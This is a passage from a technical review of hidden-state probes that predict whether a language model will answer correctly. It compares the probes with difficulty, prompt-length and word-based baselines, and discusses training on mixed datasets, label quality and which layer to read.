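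A pre-generation probe therefore measures difficulty by construction, if difficulty means this model's chance of failing this question. It is useful only if it estimates that chance better than someone could from the question's length, topic or wording.

Question difficulty alone can predict correctness well. Bulut took 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and predicted whether each was correct from the share of R1's other solutions to the same problem that were correct. This reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the hidden states or the text. Bulut also rebuilt an answer-side probe that uses the hidden states at the first four generated tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems, but 0.496, about chance, when it had to distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem. Almost all the information the probe used was therefore about the problem rather than the attempt.

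Later tokens can add useful information. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe on the first 48 generated tokens scored a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question 74% of the time. But across questions, it gained only about 0.05 over a baseline that included simple facts about the question, and the test was too small to show whether that gain was real.

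The problems that are hard for a model also differ from those that are hard for people, and difficulty for people seems easier to extract from the model's hidden states. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used competition math problems with difficulty ratings computed from students' results. Probes on the end-of-prompt state predicted those ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found a similar contrast, with 0.88 for ratings based on students' results and 0.58 for GSM8K ratings based on other language models' results.

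A probe trained on correctness could rely on how hard a question is for people, and then fail in a domain where the model's strengths differ from theirs. The success probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* don't rely on this completely, since they predicted one model's failures better than the students' difficulty ratings did.

### Subtracting prompt length

Di Cicco tested one shortcut directly. In his data, the number of tokens in a programming problem predicts better than chance whether Qwen3-4B's first program will pass, so a probe might do well by detecting length. He removed this information from the hidden states by residualization:

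1. On the training problems, fit a straight line that predicts each entry of the hidden state from the prompt length L, so that h_j ≈ a_j + b_j·L. This gives 2,560 lines, one for each entry.
2. Subtract the predicted value from every entry, in both the training and test problems, leaving r_j = h_j − a_j − b_j·L.
3. Train and test the probe on these remainders.

Di Cicco repeated the procedure on 50 random splits, choosing the layer and the penalty within the training part each time. The ordinary probe had a mean AUROC of 0.881 and the residualized probe 0.842, while a classifier given only the prompt length scored 0.657. Three classifiers that were more flexible did no better with length alone. Most of the probe's performance therefore doesn't come from a linear effect of length.

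Subtracting a linear fit to length leaves any nonlinear effect of length in place, along with the effects of other surface features. Di Cicco's problems came in easy, medium and hard tiers, but he didn't test how well the tiers alone would predict success. Residualization can also remove too much. If long problems are harder for the model, part of what it subtracts is useful. Because he trained and tested on the same benchmark, the experiment doesn't show whether a residualized probe would transfer better.

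### What the words alone can predict

A classifier trained on the prompt's words is a much tougher competitor than prompt length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used TF-IDF, which counts the words in each prompt and gives rare words more weight. The AUROC scores on LiveCodeBench, the source of Di Cicco's problems, include:

| Model | Probe | Words (TF-IDF) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
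| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

These probes predict whether any of five programs passes, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Di Cicco's. Still, they suggest that his probe's lead over prompt length greatly overstates how much the hidden state adds beyond the text. On math, the probes usually had a larger lead. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe averaged 0.84 over three datasets, compared with 0.64 for the word counts. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B was an exception. When it gave a single answer to each problem, the probe scored 0.68, below the 0.73 for prompt length alone.

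Kazei found that the probe's lead over text-based classifiers also varies between models on the same questions. He compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that use only the prompt or information about its category, on samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. On PopQA, the probe's accuracy was 24.9 percentage points higher for Llama 3.2 3B but only 4.4 points higher for Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA, it was 21.3 points higher for Llama and 9.6 points higher for Qwen3-1.7B. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its probe led by only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it tends to get wrong.

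Llama's correctness probe was also the only one of his probes that transferred well. This would fit the idea that a probe transfers when it detects something about the model's knowledge and fails when it has mostly learned the wording of the source questions. With so few models, though, it could be a coincidence.

### Difficulty features that beat the probe

Both of these comparisons train and test the text classifiers on the same dataset. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, also compared probes with simple baselines under transfer. They asked small models to write the conclusion that follows from a list of premises. When predictions were made just before the answer, a classifier using four difficulty features, including the number of premises, proof depth and prompt length, beat every hidden-state probe.

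The main text gives no scores for this comparison. The task also favors the baseline, because the number of premises and the depth of the proof largely determine how hard a synthetic logic problem is. No one has such a list of features for trivia or medical questions. Still, the result shows that a few simple facts about a question can predict success under transfer better than a hidden-state probe.

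*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a more mixed result on another synthetic logic task, using answer-side probes that use the text up to the final-answer line. On 599 questions, adding hidden states to features of the written answer raised AUROC by 0.095. When the baseline also included proof depth and prompt length, the gain was only 0.032, which could be chance. On 680 other questions, including those two features reduced the gain only from 0.111 to 0.106.

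For finished answers, Villuri and colleagues built a baseline from ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the baseline scored 0.947 and the hidden-state probe scored 0.818. These models mostly failed by writing fragments, which anyone can see from the text alone.

The model's own preference for "yes" over "no" is another baseline for statement probes. In a second experiment, Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered yes all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on argument types absent from its training data. But the model's relative preference for "yes" over "no" as its first word scored 0.887 without any training. In the 4-billion-parameter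 version, this preference nearly matched the probe, scoring 0.979 against 0.989. Mishra and colleagues found a similar near-tie in their two larger models.

### Controls for a claim of robustness

A probe that keeps its AUROC on a new dataset may rely on a shortcut that also works there. A developer can check for this by training the length, difficulty and text-only baselines on the source dataset and testing them on the new one, as with the probe. Comparing them on the source dataset alone can mislead. For example, the question-embedding classifier that beat the trivia probe on TriviaQA did worse than the probe on other factual questions.

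If a probe trained on shuffled labels still appears to work, something is wrong with the data split or how the researchers selected the result. Mishra and colleagues' shuffled-label probes averaged 0.488 over all layers. When the researchers picked the best layer for each style, as they did for their main style results, the average rose to between 0.54 and 0.58, with one score as high as 0.622. Chance is therefore closer to 0.56 than to 0.5 when the best layer is picked this way, which makes the real probe's 0.631 on clinical notes less impressive.

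Shuffling the labels breaks their link to answer length as thoroughly as their link to truth, so a probe that used only length would still get low shuffled scores. Such scores therefore can't show that a probe detects correctness and not some other structure in the hidden states, although Mishra and colleagues also take them as evidence of this.

Bad labels can make a probe look accurate even in a transfer test. Villuri and colleagues first graded answers by checking for expected keywords. Whether an answer contains a keyword depends partly on its length and format, so a probe that detects these can predict the grade without detecting correctness. This shortcut also works on the target domain if answers there are graded the same way. With keyword labels, the probe scored 0.856 under transfer, and the baseline built from visible features scored 0.870. When two strong language models judged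 the answers instead, the share graded correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and the predictors that worked also changed.

Grading errors can also vary by topic. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that some datasets list only a few acceptable answers, so graders mark other correct answers as hallucinations. If this happens more often in some topics, a probe can do well by recognizing the topic. It can do the same in mixed training data by recognizing the dataset. Having a second grader check the labels reduces this risk. Kazei had a model with web search regrade all 784 answers to his benchmark. The model was stricter than the first judge, but his probes for correctness and refusal still beat a classifier based on the words of the question.

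## Does training on many datasets help?

Training a probe on several datasets usually works better than training it on one dataset that poorly matches the target, but normally not as well as training it on the target dataset itself. The gain is most reliable when some of the datasets resemble the target. Most of the evidence comes from statement and answer-side probes. In the most direct test with pre-generation probes, mixing two datasets improved the probes for two models and worsened them for a third.

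### Why a mixture might work

A probe trained on one dataset can use any feature that correlates with correct answers there, including accidental ones, such as a topic the model knows well. A second dataset has different accidental features, so a probe trained on the two together has to rely more on features that correlate with correct answers in both.

A toy calculation shows how much training on many datasets could help. Suppose each dataset's difference-of-means direction is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a dataset-specific part of length 3, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The cosine between one dataset's direction and the shared part is then 1/√(1 + 9), or about 0.32. Averaging the directions of K datasets keeps the shared part at length 1 but shrinks the dataset-specific part to length 3/√K. With nine datasets, both parts have length 1, and the cosine rises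 to about 0.71.

The same arithmetic limits how much mixing datasets can help, because part of the target's direction is specific to the target and can't be learned from the sources. Even with unlimited sources, the cosine between the probe and the target's direction rises only from 0.1 to 0.32. Averaging also doesn't remove an accidental feature that all the sources share. If one language model wrote the false answers in every dataset, a probe trained on all of them can detect that model's style instead of falsehood.

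### A high pooled score from a useless probe

Mixing datasets also creates a new shortcut, because a model's accuracy differs between them. Suppose the model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in dataset A and 30 of 100 in dataset B. A probe that detects only which dataset a question came from gives every A question the same high score and every B question the same low score. Pairing each of the 120 correct answers with each of the 80 wrong ones gives 9,600 pairs. The probe scores the correct answer higher in 6,300 of them and ties in 3,000. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.81, even though it can't tell correct answers from wrong ones within either dataset.

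| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | 6,300 |
| A | A | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 |
| B | B | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 1,050 |
| B | A | 30 × 10 = 300 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or 0.81. Within each dataset, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. A developer can't use the probe to predict which questions in either dataset the model will get wrong, yet its pooled score is higher than the trivia probes' average score on their own source dataset.

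Testing on a random held-out part of the mixed data doesn't expose the problem, because that part contains the same two datasets. The scores therefore have to be computed separately for each dataset. The shortcut also affects training, because a logistic regression fitted to the pooled questions lowers its loss by separating A from B. On a new dataset, such a probe would score questions partly by whether they resemble A or B. Statement-probe datasets with equal numbers of true and false claims don't have this shortcut, so good results from mixing them may not carry over to pre-generation probes.

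### Forty-one datasets and one direction

The first researchers to train on mixed tasks fine-tuned the language model itself. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two of these studies. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned on a varied mixture of tasks and found that performance fell on a held-out dataset but remained decent. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported good results on a couple of unseen datasets but did not test this systematically. Fine-tuning can change how a model represents its own errors, so neither result shows how well a probe would work on a frozen model.

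The claim that variety makes probes on a frozen model transfer goes back largely to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, with both correct and incorrect answers. Their statement probes read the end of a text that already contains an answer. They trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested on eight datasets from the other three tasks: short factual questions, summarization and sentence completion. The average accuracies on those eight datasets for Llama 2 7B, where guessing gives 50%, are:

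| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the target's task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All 49 datasets, including the target | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Training on 41 datasets rather than on TruthfulQA alone raises accuracy by 15 to 20 points. Some of that gain probably comes from TruthfulQA being a weak training source, but accuracy also generally rose as the number of training tasks increased from one to 14. Using 10 examples per dataset gave about the same result as using 800, which is the main evidence that variety matters more than volume. Ten examples from each of 41 datasets make only 410, but the method apparently needs more labeled examples than that, because it also used 100 validation examples per dataset to choose which parts of the model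 to read.

On the three datasets of short factual questions, the two probes trained on other tasks scored 70.7% and 71.0%, slightly better than the 69.5% from asking the model whether the supplied answer was correct. Averaged over all eight datasets, the probes led by 4.5 to 5.7 points.

Training on many datasets may also have helped because the false answers shared accidental features. Liu and colleagues took the correct answers from the datasets, but had GPT-4 Turbo write false answers for most of the datasets that didn't supply any. A probe could therefore have learned GPT-4 Turbo's style from some datasets and used it to identify false answers in others. The logistic probe reached 95.9% on one set of news summaries when its training data included that set, which suggests that the false summaries were easy to recognize for reasons other than being false.

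### Seven datasets and seven directions

Azizian and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with answer-side probes. They used seven datasets covering factual questions, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the other six, mainly using Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state at the end of its answer. In every case, this probe performed substantially worse than one trained on the dataset being tested.

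To test whether a single linear direction was too simple, the researchers also trained a mixture of 16 small neural networks on the same six datasets. A gating layer routed each hidden state among the networks, so different networks could specialize in different kinds of question. The mixture did no better than the single linear probe. It also did worse than the linear probe trained on the target, even when the researchers chose the mixture's settings using the target's labels. A more flexible probe can learn several source-specific rules, but the source data don't show which rule the target requires.

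The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they compare their mixed probes with different baselines. Liu and colleagues mainly use two methods that need no probe: asking the model to judge the answer, and using the probability the model gives it. They also measure the gain over a probe trained only on TruthfulQA. Azizian and colleagues use a probe trained on the target, which is harder to beat. Liu and colleagues' logistic probe also gained about 10 points when they added the target and its related datasets to the training data. Both sets of results fit the toy calculation, in which training on a mix of datasets works better than training on a single source but doesn't capture whatever is specific to the target.

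Azizian and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the probes' directions being nearly orthogonal. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). But nearly orthogonal directions can still share a useful part. In the toy calculation, the directions for any two datasets have a cosine of only 0.1, yet averaging recovers the part they share. As discussed earlier, ordinary cosines also predict transfer poorly when they ignore how the target data vary. Azizian and colleagues' stronger evidence is that a weighted combination of the other six probes, fitted to the target's labels, still fell short of the probe trained on the target.

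Most of the difficulty goes away when the training mixture includes the target domain. A single linear probe trained on all seven datasets performed only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3.3 70B across several kinds of truth and lying. Probes trained on one kind sometimes failed badly on others, with an AUROC of about 0.28 in one case, but a probe trained on all of them did well on all of them. A single direction can therefore work for many known domains, but training on some of them won't necessarily find a direction that works for the rest.

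A mixed probe might learn the dataset shortcut because datasets may be easier to tell apart than right and wrong answers are. In the plots of Azizian and colleagues, the hidden states of most tasks form separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers is small by comparison.

Training on a mixture doesn't solve the threshold problem either. Azizian and colleagues trained on all datasets but one and measured how often the probe accepted wrong answers on the dataset left out. They aimed for a rate of at most 30%. With the default threshold it averaged 34%, and in the worst fifth of cases it was at least 69%. They then set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples outside the training set to limit the error rate. The standard version lowered the average to 25%, but a fifth of cases still had rates of 47% or more. A version designed for multiple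 tasks lowered the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers, compared with 52% with the default threshold.

### Variety or just more data?

A mixture may beat a single dataset only because it contains more labels, and the effect of extra labels can be large. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained statement probes on up to a million labels. For probes that use every layer and token of Qwen2.5 models, they fitted this formula to the results on true and false factual statements:

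error = F + (0.5 − F) × B/(B + D√N)

Here the error is 1 minus AUROC, D is the number of labels, and N is the model's size in billions of parameters. F, the lowest error the probe can reach for a model of that size, is 0.15 × N^(−0.22), and B is 3,400. For a 7-billion-parameter model, F is about 0.10. By the formula, AUROC then rises from 0.68 with 1,000 labels to 0.80 with 4,000, even though all the labels come from the same dataset.

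These numbers apply to a large probe tested on its own dataset. Simpler probes that use only the last token needed fewer labels to approach their lowest error, and training the trivia probes discussed earlier on more than about 2,560 questions did not improve their results on other datasets. The size of this confound therefore varies, but only an experiment with a fixed number of labels can rule it out.

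The largest reported gains from training on many datasets come from an experiment that doesn't clearly show that the number of datasets caused them. *The Confidence Manifold* compared statement probes trained on TruthfulQA alone with probes trained on three datasets, testing both on datasets outside their training data. Average AUROC rose from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral 7B and from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B. The other three instruction-tuned models gained between 0.11 and 0.32, but the three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05. The GPT-2 models were older and smaller than the others and had no instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show which of these differences matters. TruthfulQA was also the only dataset used alone for training, and training on one of the others alone might have produced much of the same improvement.

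Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, kept the training set at 1,800 examples however many datasets it came from. They mostly tested answer-side probes, on question answering and summarization. Their metric measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system discards the answers it trusts least. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0. For a small neural network that uses middle-layer hidden states averaged over the answer, the scores on short-answer datasets are:

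| Source of the 1,800 training examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The target dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Many datasets, with the target left out | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Training on several datasets helps in both comparisons here, but the rest of the study supports only one of these results. Stacey and colleagues tested 11 methods on each of the two models, giving 22 cases. The broad mixture, which included datasets from the target's own task, beat a single dataset from that task in 18 of them. Several datasets from a different task beat a single one in only eight, including just one of the 11 for Gemma. These counts are rough because each result depends partly on which dataset served as the single source. Still, they suggest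 that a developer with a fixed labelling budget gains more by spreading it over datasets that include some close to the target than by adding variety without regard to the target.

For long answers, almost every method scored close to zero on new datasets, whichever training mixture was used. When a language model judged answer quality, the neural network did somewhat better for Llama, but it scored 0.14 whether it was trained on the broad mixture or on a single dataset from the same task.

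Stacey and colleagues also tried reading the last prompt token, which makes the network a pre-generation probe. Averaged over the two models and three datasets, it scored 0.46 when trained on the target, 0.25 when trained on the broad mixture, and 0.07 when trained only on datasets from a different task. The network that averaged over the answer scored 0.58, 0.29 and 0.25 in the same three settings, so the pre-generation version depended more on having related datasets in the mixture. This part of the study has no single-dataset comparison, so it can't show how much the variety itself contributed.

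On short answers, a method that needs no training beat all but one of the transferred methods in the 11-method comparison. It uses the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, and it scored 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma. A pre-generation probe can't use this probability because the answer doesn't exist yet.

### Mixing trivia and math before the answer

Yang and colleagues compared pre-generation probes trained on a single dataset with probes trained on a mix of datasets. The label for each question is the model's expected accuracy, μ, which is the probability that a sampled answer is correct. They estimate μ as the share of correct answers among 100 samples. They call the agreement between a predicted probability s and μ "capability calibration" and measure it with a Brier score, the average of (s − μ)².

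Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70 of 100 attempts. A prediction of 0.7 has a capability Brier score of 0, because that score compares the prediction with the model's success rate. Judged against one randomly chosen answer, the same prediction has an average Brier score of 0.21, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Yang and colleagues prove that the difference is always μ(1 − μ) averaged over the questions, where μ is the model's success rate on each question, so the two kinds of score aren't comparable.

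Expected accuracy depends on the sampling temperature, but reducing the temperature to a quarter of the recommended value changed the average on three datasets by at most one percentage point. Probes trained on labels estimated from 10 sampled answers per question did about as well as those trained on labels estimated from 100.

For the mixing experiment, they trained linear probes on TriviaQA, on GSM8K, or on both. They tested them on SimpleQA, which has hard factual questions, on the MATH and AIME problems, and on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and GPQA. The factual and math targets are related to one of the sources, and the exam questions are less closely related to either. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

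| Model | Trained on | SimpleQA | MATH | AIME | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | TriviaQA | 0.040 | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.123 |
| | GSM8K | 0.604 | 0.050 | 0.162 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| | Both | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.114 |
| | Target | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.059 | 0.127 | 0.108 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| | GSM8K | 0.518 | 0.068 | 0.157 | 0.112 | 0.160 |
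| | Both | 0.061 | 0.138 | 0.095 | 0.142 | 0.168 |
| | Target | 0.031 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.099 | 0.157 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.107 | 0.151 |
| | GSM8K | 0.863 | 0.040 | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.227 |
| | Both | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.082 | 0.126 |
| | Target | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.097 | 0.088 | 0.146 |

Training on both TriviaQA and GSM8K, rather than TriviaQA alone, improves the average score across the five targets for two models, lowering it from 0.114 to 0.090 for Olmo and from 0.105 to 0.090 for gpt-oss, but raises it from 0.111 to 0.121 for Qwen. The mixture scores much better than GSM8K alone for all three models, mainly because probes trained only on GSM8K do very badly on SimpleQA. If the mixed probes used all of both datasets, they also had twice as much data, which makes Qwen's worse score more surprising.

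The mixture doesn't consistently help on the related targets. On MATH, it is worse than GSM8K alone for all three models, and worse than either source alone for Qwen and gpt-oss, although Yang and colleagues mention MATH as an example of a dataset where the mixture often does well. On AIME, it beats both sources for every model, though the test has only 90 questions. On both exam-question datasets, it does better than either source for gpt-oss and worse than either for Qwen.

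Differences in base rate probably explain part of this. The three models solve 93% to 96% of GSM8K, so a probe trained on it tends to predict success. Adding TriviaQA, where they answer 49% to 65% correctly, may lower the probe's predicted probabilities of success. That would help on AIME and SimpleQA, where the models do much worse than on GSM8K, and hurt on MATH, where they solve 83% to 96%. If so, mixing mostly corrected the average prediction and did little to improve the ranking of questions, but Brier scores alone can't show whether this is the case.

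Accuracy also differs enough between the two sources to create the shortcut described above. For Olmo, a probe that only distinguished trivia from math would have a pooled AUROC of 0.77 on an equal mix of the two. Yang and colleagues avoid this misleading result by scoring each dataset separately.

A probe can beat other probes and still predict worse than a constant guess. The models answer 2% to 4% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so predicting failure every time gives a Brier score of at most 0.02 for Olmo and 0.04 for gpt-oss. Every transferred probe in the table scores worse. On MATH, gpt-oss is correct so often that predicting success every time gives at most 0.043, compared with 0.055 for the mixed probe.

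### Choosing the source

The choice of dataset can matter more than the number of datasets. Yang and colleagues also trained a probe on SimpleQA alone, and its Brier scores on GSM8K were between 0.44 and 0.85. Its training examples were almost all failures, so it underestimated how often the models succeed on GSM8K, where they get most questions right. The GSM8K probes made the opposite mistake on SimpleQA. The TriviaQA probes never scored worse than 0.24 on any dataset, probably in part because the models get many TriviaQA questions right and many wrong. When a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on the training dataset, the probe gets few examples of the rarer outcome and a misleading base rate.

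Answer length also matters. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained answer-side probes to detect invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. To label the data, Claude searched the web and marked each name, date or citation as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels.

In one study, researchers trained linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B on either long, detailed answers or short answers to TriviaQA questions, and tested each kind on the other. On short answers, the long-form probes came within 0.05 AUROC of the short-form probes. On long answers, the short-form probes scored about 0.10 lower than the long-form probes. The long-form probes had more labels for the same number of examples, because a long answer contains many labelled items. However, the gap on long answers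 remained about the same no matter how many short examples were used for training, so the number of labels is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Obeso and colleagues found that training on a mixture of long and short answers worked best overall, although long answers alone also worked well. A linear probe trained on the mixture scored 0.856 on long answers to unseen medical prompts and 0.854 on long answers like those in its training data. It scored 0.845 on MATH, even though its training labels covered names and dates, not reasoning. They did not compare it with a probe trained on the target domain, so we don't know how much better such a probe would score.

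Developers can't apply this method directly to a pre-generation probe, because one long answer can contain both true and invented details. They would need to give each answer a single label, such as the share of its details that are unsupported, and average that label over several sampled answers, much as Yang and colleagues do with correctness.

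## Which layer should the probe read, and does combining layers help?

One pass over a prompt produces a hidden state at every layer, and a probe trained at one layer may transfer to a new domain when a probe trained at another does not. Researchers usually choose a layer with a sweep. They train a probe at each layer, score the probes on the same questions, and keep the layer whose probe scores highest. The sweep adds little compute because the language model runs only once per prompt, however many layers the researchers store. For transfer, the important choice is which questions to score the probes on.

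### Three rules for picking a layer

Let A(S → D, ℓ) be the AUROC of a probe trained on source data S at layer ℓ and scored on unseen questions from dataset D, and let T be the target dataset.

| Rule | Layer it picks | Target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Source validation | Highest A(S → S, ℓ) | None |
| Held-out source dataset | Highest average of A(S without D → D, ℓ), with each source dataset D left out in turn | None |
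| Target | Highest A(S → T, ℓ) | Required |

The most common way to choose a layer is by validation on the source data. Kazei applies each correctness probe to new datasets at the layer where it scored highest on its source dataset. For probes that read finished answers, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, choose the layer with the highest validation AUROC averaged over several source domains. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, so that the choice can't bias the scores on held-out sets.

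Leaving out a source dataset when choosing the layer is closer to using the probe on a new domain, because it favors layers whose probes still work on a different dataset. It needs at least two source datasets, and with only two or three, the average score across held-out datasets would be noisy. No published comparison seems to show whether this method picks better layers for correctness probes than source validation does.

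The target rule is legitimate if the labels used to pick the layer are separate from the test questions, but the result is then no longer zero-shot. Often the same questions are used both to pick the layer and to test the probe. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 trained on one multiple-choice benchmark reached 67.8% accuracy on another, at the layer that did best on the second benchmark's test set. A developer with no labels from the second benchmark couldn't have known which layer that was.

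### How much the target rule inflates a result

Part of the inflation is due to chance. Suppose probes have a true AUROC of 0.60 at every layer of a 32-layer model, and the test set has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The measured AUROC at any one layer has a standard error of about 0.04. Probes at neighboring layers make similar mistakes, so the 32 scores are correlated. If they behave like five independent scores, the highest will average about 0.65.

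*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this effect in probes for an unrelated task, without a change of domain. The peak accuracy over twelve layers was 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task, than the accuracy at a layer chosen using other parts of the data.

The inflation can be larger when the domain changes, because some layers suit the target domain better. In the medical study of writing styles, for example, picking the best layer for each style made the average loss look about two fifths smaller. Choosing the layer with GSM8K labels also somewhat improved the trivia probes' results on GSM8K.

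A layer that really suits the target domain will keep its advantage on new questions from that domain, but it may not be the best layer for the next domain. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that, for image classifiers, the best layer on one dataset of corrupted images was often not the best on a second dataset with the same corruption.

### Source scores can hide a bad layer

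In the clearest example of source validation going wrong, Poulis and colleagues trained statement probes for Llama 3.1 8B on simple sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." Probes from layer 4 of 32 onward were almost perfect on held-out sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they scored nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds.

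The early probes had learned a direction that separates true from false in affirmative sentences but reverses in negated ones. At layer 7, this direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance in the hidden states, while a general direction that works for both kinds of sentence explained about 10%. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers.

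Source validation can't detect this problem, because the source scores are nearly tied from layer 4 on. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* breaks ties in favor of the earliest layer, a rule that could pick one of the layers that fail. Holding out a source dataset would expose those layers, but only if one of the source datasets contained negations.

Poulis and colleagues also found that the truth of arithmetic statements becomes readable much later in the network than the truth of simple facts. A layer chosen on factual questions may therefore be too early for mathematics.

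Stacey and colleagues measured the effect of depth in six models, with small neural networks that average the hidden states over a finished answer. These are the mean scores over three question-answering datasets, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one:

| Layer | Trained on the target | Trained on a broad mixture without the target | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
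| 8 before | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 before | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 after | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 8 after | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 12 after | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Reading the last layer instead of the middle one lowers the score by only 0.04 when the probe trains on the target task, but by 0.15 when it trains on a different task. On Llama 3.1 8B, a last-layer probe trained on a different task with four times as many examples still scored only 0.09, compared with 0.32 for the middle layer. Individual last-layer scores are noisy, though. On one dataset, one training run gave −0.33, while five runs averaged −0.02.

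The middle layer is a good default in these results, but it fails for Qwen2.5-3B. When trained on the broad mixture, that model's probe scored 0.09 at the middle layer and 0.34 eight layers later. The later layer also scored best when the probe was trained on the target, so a sweep would have found it. In all six models, the layer that scored best with target training was within 0.03 of the best layer for probes trained on the broad mixture, and within 0.09 for probes trained on a different task. Those sweeps used the target datasets, so they don't directly test choosing a layer with source validation data. But they suggest that in-domain scores, averaged over several datasets, are a usable guide to which layer to read.

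### Layer choice before the answer

The best layer for a pre-generation probe also varies by dataset. Mrykhin and Malykh swept the layers of three Qwen3 models and found that the median best depth was 58% of the way through the network for TriviaQA, 69% for GSM8K and 83% for the medical exam questions of MedQA. In a 36-layer model, the TriviaQA and MedQA depths are about nine layers apart. This gap may matter little if probe scores are similar across those layers, and the trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did stop improving in the middle layers.

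*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on layer choice for pre-generation probes in a new domain. The researchers showed a model a programming problem and a program it had written earlier, and asked for a one-word verdict on whether the program was correct. They trained a logistic regression on the activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the verdict would be right. As with a statement probe, the prompt contains a candidate answer, but the label describes the verdict the model is about to give.

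In one experiment with Python, C++ and Java, the layer was chosen on data in the training language and the probe was tested on programs in another language. AUROC fell from 0.761 to 0.668 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 0.774 to 0.668 for gpt-oss-20b. When Qwen3-Coder's probe was trained on one Python benchmark and tested on another, its AUROC was 0.480 in one direction and 0.516 in the other.

A better layer wouldn't have fixed the probe's drop in performance on a new language. For Qwen3-Coder, Campos and colleagues compared the ordinary probe, using the layer that turned out best on the new language, with a narrower probe that reads only six learned dimensions of the hidden state. In 13 of 18 comparisons, the narrower probe did better at most of the layers they tried.

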